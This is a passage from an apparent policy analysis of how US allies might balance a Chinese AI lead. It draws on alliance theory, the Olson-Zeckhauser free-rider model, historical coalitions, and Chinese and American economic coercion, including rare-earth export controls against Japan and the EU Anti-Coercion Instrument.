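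John Mearsheimer agrees with Waltz that states fear a potential hegemon, a state strong enough to dominate its region. But balancing is expensive, so in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) he argues that a threatened state would rather leave it to another state, which political scientists call buck-passing. Neighbours with a land border can seldom do this because they would be attacked first, while states far away or across a sea often can.

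Randall Schweller's *Unanswered Threats* (2006) argues that leaders often recognise a danger but do too little about it for domestic reasons, as in Britain and France in the 1930s. Balancing takes money and sacrifice, and a government is less likely to ask for them if it fears losing power, if its leaders disagree about the threat, or if society is deeply divided. Schweller's earlier article argues that some states join the stronger side in hope of gain rather than out of fear.

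### Predictions for Japan, India and Germany

None of the four theories was written with AI in mind, so using them to make predictions about a Chinese AI lead takes some interpretation. The table assumes that China's best systems stay clearly ahead for a year or two and that the United States still wants to lead a coalition.

| Theory | Japan | India | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waltz: balance against power | Moves closer to Washington if the lead makes China the strongest state, and copies Chinese methods | The same | The same |
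| Walt: balance against threat | Balances hard, because China is near and disputes its territory | Balances, mainly along its land border | Does little, because Russia is the nearer threat |
| Mearsheimer: pass the cost | Relies on the United States, but arms quickly if American support looks doubtful | Guards its border and leaves the sea to others | Leaves Asia to others |
| Schweller: domestic divisions | Acts if parties and business leaders agree on the danger | Acts if leaders accept the cost of closer ties with Washington | Acts late if exporters and security officials disagree |

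Waltz's row is the least certain. He measured power by population, territory, resources, economic and military strength, and political competence, so an AI lead would matter only to the extent that it increased some of these. He also meant to explain broad patterns among states, not the decisions of any one government.

Germany would be a better test of the theories than Japan, because three of the four predict that Japan will balance against China sooner or later. If Germany responded to a Chinese lead by restricting trade with China and paying for a common AI effort, that would support Waltz over Mearsheimer.

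AI might also change how well distance protects a country. An army loses strength as it moves away from home, but a system that finds weaknesses in computer networks works as well in Frankfurt as in Taipei. Walt's reasoning implies that a Chinese lead in hacking should worry Germany much more than a lead in drones or factory robots.

Analysts also disagree about whether Asian states could balance China by themselves. The Cato Institute's *Security Threats in Contemporary World Politics* sets out the case for American primacy, which holds that China's neighbours are too weak to do so. Defense Priorities (2024), a Washington think tank that favours a smaller American role abroad, argues that they are strong enough and that American protection discourages them from trying. Defence budgets could support either view. Japan, India, South Korea and Australia together spend less than China, but a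 defender does not need to spend as much as an attacker who has to cross a sea or the Himalayas.

Governments may also have good reasons to wait. *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* examines the value of delay in 1930s Europe and in Southeast Asia today. A government that waits learns more about a rival's intentions and avoids making an enemy unnecessarily. An AI lead would make waiting especially tempting, because estimates of its size are so uncertain.

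### Olson and Zeckhauser's model

If these states formed an alliance, they would probably contribute too little to it, and the largest would pay more than its share. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) explain why in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, which treats deterrence as a public good.

A small example shows the logic. Four members value a shared amount of deterrence, Q, at 10, 4, 3 and 3 times ln Q, the natural logarithm of Q. The logarithm means that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. A unit costs 1, and whoever buys it pays the full price. For a member with weight a, one more unit is worth

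a/Q,

so it keeps buying until a/Q falls to 1, which happens when Q = a. Outside an alliance, the four would buy 10, 4, 3 and 3 units.

Inside the alliance, the largest member still wants 10 units. Once it has bought them, another unit is worth only 0.4 to the second member and 0.3 to each of the others, so they buy nothing and the largest member pays for all 10 of the alliance's units.

Yet at that point another unit is worth 1 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 2 to the four members together, twice what it costs. If they decided jointly, they would keep adding units until the value of another unit to the group, 20/Q, equalled its cost of 1, at Q = 20. Their combined net benefit would rise from about 36 to about 40.

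How they divide the bill determines whether they can agree. The table gives each member's benefit after paying its share.

| Member's weight | 10 units, largest pays for everything | 20 units, whole bill split 10:4:3:3 | 20 units, only the extra 10 split 10:4:3:3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

Splitting the whole cost in proportion to benefits would leave the three smaller members worse off than free-riding does, so they would refuse. If the members split only the cost of the extra units, all four gain, although the largest member pays for 15 of the 20 units and gets half of the benefit. An American president could therefore do better by offering to match new contributions than by demanding strictly proportional payments, which might yield nothing.

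Olson and Zeckhauser consider moral appeals to small allies useless because small allies, like large ones, follow their own interests. They recommend changing the incentives by having members share the cost of each additional unit of the collective good.

Threats are not much use to the largest member either. An ally that pays too little knows that abandoning it could hand its territory and industry to the enemy. A small member also has more to gain from hard bargaining, since the large member's contribution is much bigger than its own.

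### Private benefits

The United States has 45 percent of the coalition's GDP at market exchange rates but pays 55 percent of its defence spending. That is still far below the 100 percent in the example. One reason, according to Olson and Zeckhauser, is that armed forces also serve purely national purposes. India would keep a large army to face Pakistan even if the other members guaranteed its safety from China.

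Suppose the second member in the example gets an additional private benefit of 2 ln q from its own forces, q, because it needs them on a border that the others do not care about. It now buys until

4/10 + 2/q = 1,

which gives q = 3.3. The largest member still wants a total of 10, so it cuts its own purchase to 6.7. The burden is more even, but the alliance is no better defended. Olson and Zeckhauser expected private benefits to increase the total as well, and in this example they would do so if the largest member had private reasons to buy more. New Japanese spending may therefore relieve the American budget without adding much to the coalition's strength, unless Washington keeps its own spending up.

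The theory implies that allies that distrust one another, or have quarrels of their own, may keep larger forces than close allies do. Olson and Zeckhauser warned that too much unity could be expensive for the United States. But forces built for a country's own purposes are harder to coordinate and may be in the wrong place.

Later work qualified the assumption that defence is a pure public good. *On the Economic Theory of Alliances* (1975) points out that some defence is divisible and that an ally can withhold it from others. For example, a destroyer guarding Australian ports cannot guard Japanese ones at the same time.

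AI is even easier to withhold. The American owner of the coalition's best model could deny it to governments that contribute nothing, which would be impossible with deterrence. That should reduce free-riding, but it would also give other members a reason to fund weaker models of their own, in case Washington or the company cut them off.

### Evidence from military budgets

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their theory on 1964 data for 14 NATO members. They ranked the countries by national output and by the share of output spent on defence, and found that larger economies tended to spend a larger share. The rank correlation was 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relationship, and it was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Data for 1960 gave 0.64. Defence spending ranged from 1.7 percent of output in Luxembourg to 9 percent in the United States.

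Portugal was the main exception. It had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-highest share of it on defence, 7.7 percent, because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. That war was of no use to NATO, so Portugal's spending on it is a good example of paying for a private benefit.

NATO members divided the cost of shared depots and pipelines by negotiated percentages, so each paid only part of any addition. For these facilities, the relationship between a country's income and the share of income it spent reversed, with a correlation of −0.54, meaning that smaller countries tended to pay relatively more. This supports the idea that splitting the cost of each extra unit reduces free-riding, though private benefits explain part of the result because the facilities were in continental Europe and the host countries eventually owned them.

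Events after the Cold War also seem to fit the theory. Lind notes that many American allies cut their military capabilities in the 1990s while the United States took on wider ambitions. But Walt's theory would predict the same cuts, because the Soviet threat had disappeared.

Threat appears to explain recent defence budgets better than size does. The Baltic states and Poland are far smaller than the United States but close to Russia, and they now spend larger shares of GDP on defence than it does. Olson and Zeckhauser expected a country on the enemy's border to value defence more highly, but their simple rule that large members carry the burden no longer describes NATO well.

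The rule does not describe the coalition well either. The same test on SIPRI's spending figures for 2025, with Europe counted as one member, gives a rank correlation of only 0.31, and six observations are too few to conclude much. Japan has the third-largest economy of the six at market exchange rates but spends the smallest share of it on its military. South Korea has the second-smallest economy but spends a larger share than any member except the United States, because it borders North Korea.

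### Balancing before modern Europe

Most evidence that states balance against a dominant power comes from modern Europe, where coalitions stopped Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, object that balance-of-power theory was built to explain those cases, so those cases cannot show that it holds elsewhere. Waltz had claimed that hegemony led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate".

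Their book therefore examines eight cases outside modern Europe, from about 900 BCE to 1900 CE. The cases include Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, the warring states of ancient China, the Americas before and after European conquest, and East Asia under Chinese leadership. The contributors asked whether one state came to dominate and whether the others tried to stop it.

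Under one strict definition of balancing, an action counts only if it is meant to check the state that might dominate the whole system. A king who allied with Assyria against a local enemy was helping the potential hegemon, even if he thought he was restoring a balance. By this standard, much of what coalition members spend on defence today would not count as balancing against China.

In these cases the usual outcome was hegemony. According to a reader's notes on the book, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), balancing played a role "only about half of the time", though this is a rough summary. *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon's review of this and three other books, concludes that the strong version of balance-of-power theory does not fit the evidence, although a weaker version might.

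Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why balancing may fail. Each state would rather leave the effort to others, the problem Olson and Zeckhauser described. States may also misjudge who the main threat is and help one potential hegemon rise while resisting another. Powerful people at home often block reforms that would let a state copy the leader's strengths, because those reforms would hurt them. The rising state can also offer its opponents separate deals, as Qin did with its six main rivals before it finished conquering them in 221 BCE.

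In the same account, a state's strength affects its choice. The weakest states hide or side with the potential hegemon because their resistance would make no difference. The strongest are most able to resist. States in the middle often hedge, working with the rising power while encouraging others to contain it. Apart from the United States, most coalition members are probably in this middle group when they act alone.

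These cases are a useful corrective to Waltz, but the coalition has advantages that Qin's rivals lacked. Its members already have treaties, joint war plans and decades of experience working together. The book leaves out international organisations because the premodern world had none of importance. Conquest was also more profitable then. Farmland was the main source of wealth, so each victory gave the winner more taxes and soldiers for the next one.

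AI could restore some of that cumulative advantage. If a leading system greatly speeds up the development of its successor, a small lead might grow, and opponents who waited would face a stronger rival each month. But waiting is much less dangerous if followers can copy advances quickly, as Chinese laboratories have done with American ones.

### Land powers and sea powers

Five centuries of great-power alliances suggest that whether states ally against a leading power depends as much on what kind of power it is as on its strength. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) found that great powers often formed coalitions against Europe's leading land power but much less often against the world's leading sea power. As power at sea became more concentrated, opposing coalitions became fewer and smaller, and more states allied with the leader than against it.

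No great coalition formed against the United States after 1991. One partial explanation is that a large army next door can take a country's territory, while a sea power mostly wants access to markets. Another possible explanation is that many of the states that might have joined one were democracies that already relied on American protection.

*Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson, 2007) reports that great powers consistently opposed leading land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but did not consistently oppose weaker ones. A coalition against a land power may therefore form only when the danger is already severe.

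China has features of both a land power and a sea power. It borders 14 countries by land, disputes territory with India, and claims Taiwan and islands that Japan controls, but its large navy and its exports are more typical of a sea power. Japan and India mostly see China as a neighbour that wants territory, while Germany mostly sees it as a customer and an industrial competitor.

How Beijing used an AI lead could therefore matter more than its size. The European record suggests that China's neighbours would cooperate more closely with each other if Beijing used better systems to press its territorial claims. If it instead sold cheap, excellent AI services and asked for little in return, the maritime record suggests that many governments would accept, perhaps including some in the coalition.

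### The coalitions of the world wars

The most optimistic reading of the coalition's size comes from military history. In *Could Allies Decide the Future of the Indo-Pacific?*, O'Brien, who teaches strategic studies at the University of St Andrews, argues that the stronger alliance usually beats the strongest single state. Germany was arguably the greatest power in Europe in both world wars, but it had weak allies and lost both times to coalitions that could produce far more. O'Brien considers the Allies' victory close to inevitable once those coalitions had formed.

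O'Brien expects production to matter just as much in a war over Taiwan. The Chinese landing failed in most of the 24 war games CSIS ran, but a failed landing would probably prolong the war rather than end it. After the first months, both sides would be fighting with equipment built during the war, which would favour China. The Chinese company DJI alone has about 80 percent of the global commercial drone market. Washington would need Japanese and South Korean factories, shipyards and bases. O'Brien thinks the two countries' combined shipbuilding capacity at least matches China's. That looks generous, since China now builds more than half of the world's merchant tonnage.

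O'Brien considers states' willingness to help as well as their capacity. North Korea has one of the world's poorest economies, yet it gave Russia more artillery shells than Europe and the United States together had given Ukraine, and then sent troops. Ukraine's much richer supporters limited what they sent and how Ukraine could use it. Japan's 2022 security strategy leaves open whether Japan would fight for Taiwan, and in 2023 Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said Australia had "absolutely not" promised to do so.

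Doubts about an alliance's unity can cause wars. O'Brien argues that German leaders attacked in 1914 and 1939 because they believed the alliances against them were too divided to stop them. In 1914 they expected Britain to stay out or arrive too late. In 1939 Hitler first made a pact with Stalin to keep the Soviet Union off the opposing side.

The history also contains the main objection to relying on the coalition's size. The Allies' greater production won the Second World War but did not prevent it. In both world wars the winning coalition formed late, and mostly because Germany and Japan attacked its future members. The United States entered the First World War 32 months after it began. In the Second, the Soviet Union supplied Germany with raw materials until Germany invaded it in June 1941, and the United States joined that December, after Pearl Harbor, 27 months after the war in Europe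 began. By then Germany had occupied most of the continent, including France.

The Allies did not free-ride much once they were under attack. Olson and Zeckhauser note that Britain maintained its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American forces grew, although their model would normally predict cuts. They explain this as a special case in which a country fighting an all-out war may want as much defence as it can get, so help from an ally does not lead it to spend less.

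A Chinese AI lead probably would not create that kind of emergency by itself. It would appear first in test scores, export orders and perhaps unexplained intrusions into computer networks, which each government could interpret differently. The United States had no alliance with Britain or the Soviet Union in 1939, whereas its present treaties should shorten the delay if China attacked an ally. But those treaties would help much less against a rival that simply has better AI.

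## How Beijing and Washington put the coalition under strain

China has often used trade to punish coalition members for political decisions, and no defence treaty obliges the others to help. Georgetown political scientist Victor Cha counts more than 600 cases of such coercion in the past 25 years, aimed at 18 countries and 470 companies, according to Financial News (2026). Since 2025, members have also faced tariffs and threats from the United States, the country best placed to organise a joint response to Beijing.

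### How Chinese pressure works

Beijing usually picks one country, restricts trade the country cannot easily replace, and offers relief if its government changes a particular policy. It relies on other governments to stay out, and they have reasons to do so because their own trade continues, some of their firms may win business the target has lost, and speaking up could make them the next target.

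China tends to begin economic coercion with a few carefully chosen sectors and companies, according to research cited in *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance* (Wolf 2026), a study for the German think tank cep. Starting small shows resolve and leaves room for talks, while letting the target see that worse may follow.

China can put pressure on other countries by refusing to buy their goods or refusing to sell them its own, and until recently it mostly refused to buy. An exporter that loses its Chinese customers can often sell elsewhere at a lower price, but a factory that cannot get a metal it needs may have to stop production. USCC finds that China has used export controls much more often and more broadly since late 2023.

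China learned from its 2010 attempt to cut off Japan's supply of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. The attempt followed a collision near disputed islands. Beijing never acknowledged the ban, and smuggling showed how little control it had over exports. By 2016 it had reduced the number of producers from over 100 to six, and in 2020 it passed an export-control law. Chinese officials can now ask licence applicants about their customers and supply chains, and so learn which foreign factories depend on which material.

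The members differ widely in how much they trade with China. The table gives approximate shares for 2024 from their own trade statistics and leaves out trade between EU countries.

| Member | Share of goods exports sold to China | Share of goods imports bought from China |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 35% | 25% |
| South Korea | 19% | 22% |
| Japan | 18% | 22% |
| European Union | 8% | 21% |
| United States | 7% | 13% |
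| United Kingdom | 5% | 12% |
| India | 3% | 16% |

Australia looks the most exposed, but the size of these shares may matter less than the kind of trade. A recent study reported by Wolf found no sign that countries give in more readily when they sell a large part of their exports to the coercing country. They resist better if the two sides sell each other similar goods, because domestic firms can then replace some of the imports. They are more vulnerable if they depend on goods that the other side has a clear advantage in making.

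Rare earths make up a tiny part of any country's import bill, yet whole industries need them. South Korea buys about half of its rare-earth minerals from China, according to CSIS's *Strategic Clarity*, and Japan buys an even larger share.

### South Korea, Australia and Lithuania

In 2016 South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American missile-defence system, to protect against North Korea. Beijing objected that the system's radar could see deep into China. Chinese tour groups stopped coming, and South Korean entertainment and cosmetics companies lost much of their Chinese business. The retailer Lotte, which had provided some of the land for THAAD, had to sell its Chinese stores for a fraction of what it had invested, CFR reports. CSIS estimates that South Korea lost over $15 billion in gross revenue, about 1 percent of its GDP at the time.

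South Korea got little help, and President Trump said it should pay for the THAAD missile system. Seoul kept the system but assured Beijing that it was not directed at any third country and did not harm China's interests. CFR takes these concessions as a sign that Seoul doubted it could hold out without American support. According to Pacific Forum (2024), the dispute also turned South Koreans against China, which they came to view even less favourably than Japan, their former colonial ruler.

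More recently, China imposed sanctions on five American subsidiaries of the South Korean Hanwha group after Seoul and Washington announced a shipbuilding deal in August 2025. The deal is an example of the allied scale that Doshi recommends, so Beijing has begun to penalize the pooling of allied capacity itself.

Australia angered Beijing by accusing it of meddling in Australian politics and by demanding answers about the origins of COVID-19. From 2020 China stopped buying Australian coal, wine, beef and other goods, and The Japan Times (2024) reports that Washington did not intervene. Coal exporters found other customers fairly quickly, but winemakers, whose most valuable market was China, had a harder time. China never restricted Australian iron ore, because no other country could supply enough of it.

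Australia did not change course, and in 2021 it joined AUKUS. China lifted most of the restrictions in 2023 and 2024, after a new government in Canberra adopted a friendlier tone. American officials later felt they could have done more for Australia and South Korea, according to Asia Society's *Resilience and Resolve*.

In 2021, Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office in Vilnius. China responded with an undeclared embargo on Lithuanian goods and also blocked products from other European countries that contained Lithuanian parts. This gave manufacturers in countries such as Germany a reason to drop their Lithuanian suppliers, which threatened the EU's single market.

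Asia Society (2024) describes an unusually broad response. The EU brought a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the United States offered economic support, Taiwan promised investment, and South Korea bought more Lithuanian goods. Australia and Britain issued statements. The sign that had angered Beijing was still on the office door in 2023, according to The Hill. But Lithuania sold very little directly to China, so it had less to lose than most coalition members would. The EU later suspended its WTO case and let it lapse without a ruling.

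### Japan since November 2025

The dispute with Japan is the most serious test so far, because Japan is a large economy and a treaty ally at the centre of any plan to balance China. On 7 November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could be a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan, the legal condition under which Japanese forces may fight in defence of another country. Beijing demanded that Takaichi retract the remark and has kept adding measures since.

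| Date | Chinese measure |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Advice to citizens not to travel to Japan, and a renewed ban on Japanese seafood |
| 6 January 2026 | A ban on exporting dual-use goods (with both civilian and military uses) to Japan's armed forces or for any purpose that could strengthen them |
| 29 June 2026 | A ban on dual-use exports to 20 more Japanese companies, and a watch list of another 20 that face open-ended security reviews |

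Geopolitechs' *China Plans to Reimpose Rare Earth Export Controls on Japan* describes the January ban, and RANE (2026) describes the June lists. Formally, the bans mostly cover military use, but they have also affected ordinary industry. *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations* (Johnson and Yoshida, 2026) reports that Chinese exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 tons in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tons in the same period of 2026. The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) found that China had sent Japan no dysprosium or terbium, which carmakers need for high-performance magnets, in the first months of the year. Shipments of some forms of tungsten used in precision tools had also stopped. Light rare earths, which are not under Chinese export controls, continued to arrive.

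Japan can replace lost Chinese tourists more easily than Japanese firms can replace dysprosium. Arrivals from mainland China were down 47 percent in October 2026, according to *Why Japan and China Are Locked in a Dispute* (Gómez, 2026). But other visitors filled much of the gap, and total arrivals from January to October fell by only 2.5 percent, according to *Why Xi's brief APEC handshake with Takaichi reflects a frozen China-Japan relationship* (Ganglani, 2026).

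Japan had 15 years to prepare after the 2010 embargo. It set up a fund of 100 billion yen ($1.2 billion) for foreign mines, stockpiles, recycling and substitutes, and invested $250 million in the Australian producer Lynas. Its dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from more than 90 percent to about 60 percent. CSIS's *China’s Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan* gives 63 percent for rare-earth metals in 2024 and adds that some of the supply from Vietnam may also depend on China. Recycling has helped more with tungsten. Mitsubishi Materials, one of the largest processors, now gets about 70 percent of its tungsten from scrap.

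The reserves may not last. In two days of discussions for the newspaper Nikkei in November, 12 experts, including a former deputy head of Japan's national security secretariat, warned that Japan may have to ration rare earths among companies and industries if the restrictions continue (유, 2026, *中 수출 규제 지속 땐 日 경제 비상사태*).

Japan's partners have offered little short-term help. The G7 countries pledged that by 2030 they would depend on no single country for more than 60 percent of their rare earths, a level Japan has almost reached. The Straits Times suggests that China has kept its pressure just low enough to avoid an American reaction. In January, CSIS called for allies to agree on mutual support before a crisis, but they had not done so by December.

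Takaichi has not retracted the remark. Voters gave her a landslide victory in February despite the pressure, as ChinaFile's *Is There An Off-Ramp for China and Japan?* (2026) notes. But at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, she declined to say whether Japan would intervene over Taiwan, calling the question hypothetical. She had answered almost the same question a year earlier, so Beijing's pressure may have made her more cautious.

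Japanese companies have not turned away from China either. In an October survey by PwC Japan, 49 percent of companies planned to keep their Chinese operations as they were, up from 39 percent a year earlier. The share considering moving production or purchasing elsewhere fell from 26 to 23 percent. The head of Sumitomo Electric, a major tungsten buyer, has called for talks with Beijing if the restrictions continue.

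### How the United States gave ground in 2025

China has also used rare earths against the United States. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. The requirement covered exports to every country, so American, European and Japanese carmakers ran short, and Suzuki temporarily stopped making its Swift model. In October China extended the controls to five more rare earths.

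In the speech that Stanford FSI summarises, Doshi said these controls effectively forced Washington to withdraw parts of its own trade and export-control policy. He called it the first time a government had used an export control "to force open market access". Under a truce that autumn, China suspended its October controls, and the United States suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it.

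China's success with the United States differed from its success in South Korea because it made the coalition's largest economy change course on technology controls, the policy that most limits China's progress in AI. It also gave Washington a reason to avoid new disputes with Beijing, including those on behalf of an ally.

### What the pressure has achieved

CSIS's *Deny, Deflect, Deter* (2023) examined eight cases of Chinese coercion between 2010 and 2021 and concluded that it "simply is not very effective". The coercion rarely did serious damage to a whole economy and had mixed results at best in changing policy. CSIS's later *Standing United Against the People's Republic of China's Economic Aggression* adds that it pushed its targets to find other markets and align more closely with the United States.

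Cha disagrees, arguing in *Protection without protectionism* that the pressure works from Beijing's point of view. The version in DC Journal gives examples of governments that later kept quiet. After China stopped buying Norwegian salmon, Norway's leaders refused to meet the Dalai Lama. South Korea and Germany, which had both lost sales in China, stayed silent when Beijing passed its security law for Hong Kong in 2020. Governments can have many reasons for silence, so each example proves little on its own. But ministers who feared punishment would hold back statements, and a count of open disputes would miss those.

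Economic theory also suggests that open disputes understate the effect. Wolf explains that if two governments know how much loss each will accept, a target that would eventually give in will do so as soon as it hears the threat. China then has no need to act, and researchers may never learn of the case. The disputes that become public therefore tend to involve stubborn targets.

The CSIS study also covered mostly import bans. Its one clear case of a supply cut was in 2010, when Japan released the Chinese fishing captain whose arrest had started the dispute. The United States also made concessions in 2025, while Japan has held out in a third case since last November. In two of these three cases, then, the target made concessions when China withheld minerals. Three cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but the 2023 verdict now looks too reassuring.

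### American tariffs and threats

The United States has also used some of the same methods against its partners. Under deals it reached in 2025, most goods from the EU, Japan and South Korea face a 15 percent American tariff. The rate on many Indian goods reached 50 percent in August 2025, half of it a penalty for buying Russian oil, while the new tariffs on most Chinese goods were about 30 percent. Washington has since lowered the Indian rate.

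In the essay that The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted, Campbell and Doshi argue that the president asked allies for the wrong things, such as smaller trade deficits and vague promises of investment, instead of a common front against Chinese overproduction. They do not object to asking allies for more. They report that allies have compared the president's approach to a "landlord seeking rent".

Early in 2026 Trump threatened an extra 10 percent tariff on eight European countries in a dispute over Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark that he wanted the United States to acquire. Denmark is a NATO member, so the alliance's leading power was demanding territory from an ally. GMF's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument* notes that Trump later withdrew the threat. Wolf lists both this episode and China's treatment of Lithuania as attempts at economic coercion.

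Doshi adds that Trump dismissed allied concerns about the effects of the war with Iran and suggested withdrawing American troops from Germany. Japan, South Korea and India buy much of their oil from the Gulf, so a war there affects them directly.

Support for Japan has been limited too. At the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, Xi broke with protocol to welcome Trump in person, according to The Korea Times' *From tarmac to APEC summit table, Japan's PM cuts a lonely figure* (2026). Trump sat beside Xi, while Takaichi sat seven places away, near the end of the table. Seating plans are weak evidence of policy, but Ganglani reports that Tokyo fears Trump's relationship with Beijing could drive the two allies apart. China also treated South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, much more warmly than Takaichi, which the Japanese government noticed. Beijing benefits if each coalition member believes it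 can get better treatment than its neighbour.

### How members have hedged

India reacted first. Days after the new American tariffs took effect, Prime Minister Narendra Modi made his first visit to China in seven years, where he and Xi agreed to act as partners, not rivals. But India did not leave the American camp, and it has since joined Pax Silica and attended the Quad's Manila summit. Business Standard's *Quad summit reassures India but leaves its strategic role uncertain* (2026) described it as reassuring that the meeting took place at all, but reported little evidence that it had changed relations with Washington.

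Other members have repaired relations with Beijing. Lee and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, both visited in January 2026. In October the EU obtained better access for some European products, more predictable licences for rare earths and a Chinese promise to limit exports of hybrid cars, according to *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a paper from GTPO, a European trade-policy group.

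The EU is also preparing for a trade conflict with China. Ma (2026), in *EU's reported China trade risk task force reflects Brussels' strategic anxiety*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites a Financial Times report that Brussels was setting up an emergency team to look for other sources of rare earths. *EU prepares for possible China trade war with €21bn minerals push* (The News International, 2026) reports that in October the EU backed 46 minerals projects worth €21 billion, which should increase supplies by 2030. Stan (2026), in *EU trade chief wants a new tool to break Europe's dependence*, reports that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also wants a legal instrument to make companies in sensitive industries use more than one supplier.

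Members are also trading more freely with one another. Britain signed a trade agreement with India in July 2025, and the EU concluded its own negotiations with India in January 2026. These agreements strengthen the coalition in one respect, by giving members customers other than China, but they would also help members manage without the United States.

Plans for independent AI follow the same logic but are much weaker. South Korea chose five groups of companies in 2025 to develop national models, India's government supports domestic developers, and the EU plans to build AI gigafactories. None has produced a model that competes with the best American ones, and Doshi expects that allies may come to depend even more on American AI.

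Public trust in the United States has fallen further than official cooperation. In the Lowy Institute's 2025 poll, 36 percent of Australians trusted the United States to act responsibly in the world, down 20 points in a year, but 80 percent considered the alliance important for Australia's security. Campbell and Doshi wrote in September 2025 that the United States had become less popular than China in many countries.

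### Whether the alliances have broken

Doshi rejects what he calls "the new pessimism", the view that Trump has made allied scale impossible. He points out that the alliances have survived serious shocks before. France left NATO's unified command in 1966, and the Vietnam War divided the United States from Europe. In 1971 President Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold without consulting the allies. The invasion of Iraq in 2003 split them again. After Trump's first term, relations recovered well enough for the Biden administration to expand the Quad and create AUKUS.

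Doshi also sees practical reasons for members to stay. As China buys less from them, they need the American market more, and they are ordering record amounts of American weapons. Spheres of influence or a Chinese-led order would leave them poorer and less safe.

The dollar shock of 1971 is probably the closest precedent, because Nixon also put a 10 percent surcharge on imports. But he removed it after four months, once the allies agreed to revalue their currencies, while the current tariffs have lasted more than a year. Washington did not threaten to take an ally's territory in any of these earlier crises. Doshi hopes future American leaders can present the worst recent policies as the product of one man's personality, but that will be harder to believe after two Trump terms than it was after one.

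Doshi's argument from dependence is also less reassuring than it sounds. It explains why members have not left, but governments that stay because they have no alternative will look for one. Doshi himself says that American partners now talk openly about relying less on the United States.

The alliances are strained but have held so far. No member has withdrawn from a defence treaty, and all of them have joined Pax Silica in the past year. Rifts can take decades to repair, though. France returned to NATO's military command in 2009, 43 years after it left. Members can also stay in a treaty while becoming less willing to accept losses for one another, and Chinese economic pressure exploits that reluctance.

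### An economic version of Article 5

The most ambitious remedy is a joint response to coercion, which Doshi calls an "economic Article 5". *Collective Resilience* (Cha, 2023) proposes a similar plan, in which members would promise in advance to restrict exports of goods for which China depends heavily on them if Beijing coerced any one of them. Each member might be too weak to deter Beijing alone, but together they supply many goods that China needs. The Japanese foreign-policy institute JIIA (2026) notes that American experts have taken up the idea.

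Wolf tested a joint response in a model of world trade with six economies and eight sectors. China first makes its exports of high-tech equipment to the EU more expensive. The EU then gives in to a political demand if retaliation would cost more than it is willing to lose. Otherwise, it imposes equally severe restrictions on its own high-tech exports to China. China looks for the mildest restriction that would make the EU give in, and imposes it only if it can tolerate its own losses.

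A simplified example with invented numbers shows why partners matter. Suppose the EU will accept a loss of 0.6 percent of its income to protect its independence, and China will accept the same to get its way. Suppose also that each percentage point of restriction costs China 0.008 percent of its income. Retaliating costs the EU less if its partners join in, because their firms then don't take over its sales in China.

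| | EU alone | EU with partners |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of retaliation to the EU, per point of restriction | 0.01% of income | 0.006% of income |
| Restriction at which the EU gives in | 60% | 100% |
| China's own loss at that level | 0.48% of income | 0.80% of income |
| China's decision | Coerces the EU | Does not try |

In Wolf's full model, a joint response also deters China in more situations than the EU could alone. But the partners gain slightly if they stay out and lose significantly if they join, so the EU would have to compensate them. This is the free-rider problem that Olson and Zeckhauser described, except that here helping also means giving up profitable sales. The partners in Wolf's model are countries with EU trade agreements. They do not include the United States, whose participation would presumably strengthen the threat.

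The model also shows that the EU would do better not to copy China's measures. Tariffs on Chinese low-tech goods such as steel deter Beijing more than restrictions on European high-tech exports do, because China needs foreign buyers for its surplus. Wolf assumes that each side knows exactly how much the other will tolerate. In reality, they may misjudge each other and end up in a trade war that neither wanted.

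The members have never adopted an economic Article 5, and Japan's case shows why it would be difficult. South Korea and Germany had no say in what Takaichi told parliament, but the clause would have required them to give up sales to China because of it. They might reasonably demand a veto over one another's statements on Taiwan, which no government would grant. The clause would also need American leadership, and Washington has been protecting its own truce with Beijing.

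The State Department has offered a weaker form of help since the Lithuanian dispute, when it set up a team to advise countries under pressure. The Japan Times reported strong demand for the team's advice in 2024. The team can help a small country find new customers, but it cannot supply Japan with dysprosium.

### The EU's anti-coercion law

The EU already has a law that could support a joint response. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows tariffs, exclusion from public contracts and limits on intellectual-property rights. The law covers both threatened and actual economic coercion. The European Commission examines a case, the member governments vote on whether it amounts to coercion, and the EU then tries to negotiate before it retaliates.

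The EU has never used its Anti-Coercion Instrument, even over Greenland. GTPO blames the voting rule, which requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments. In 27 known episodes of coercion against EU members since 2016, no more than seven countries were targets or especially exposed in any one episode, and 12 countries do not appear in any of them. Most governments therefore had little reason beyond solidarity to risk Chinese or American retaliation.

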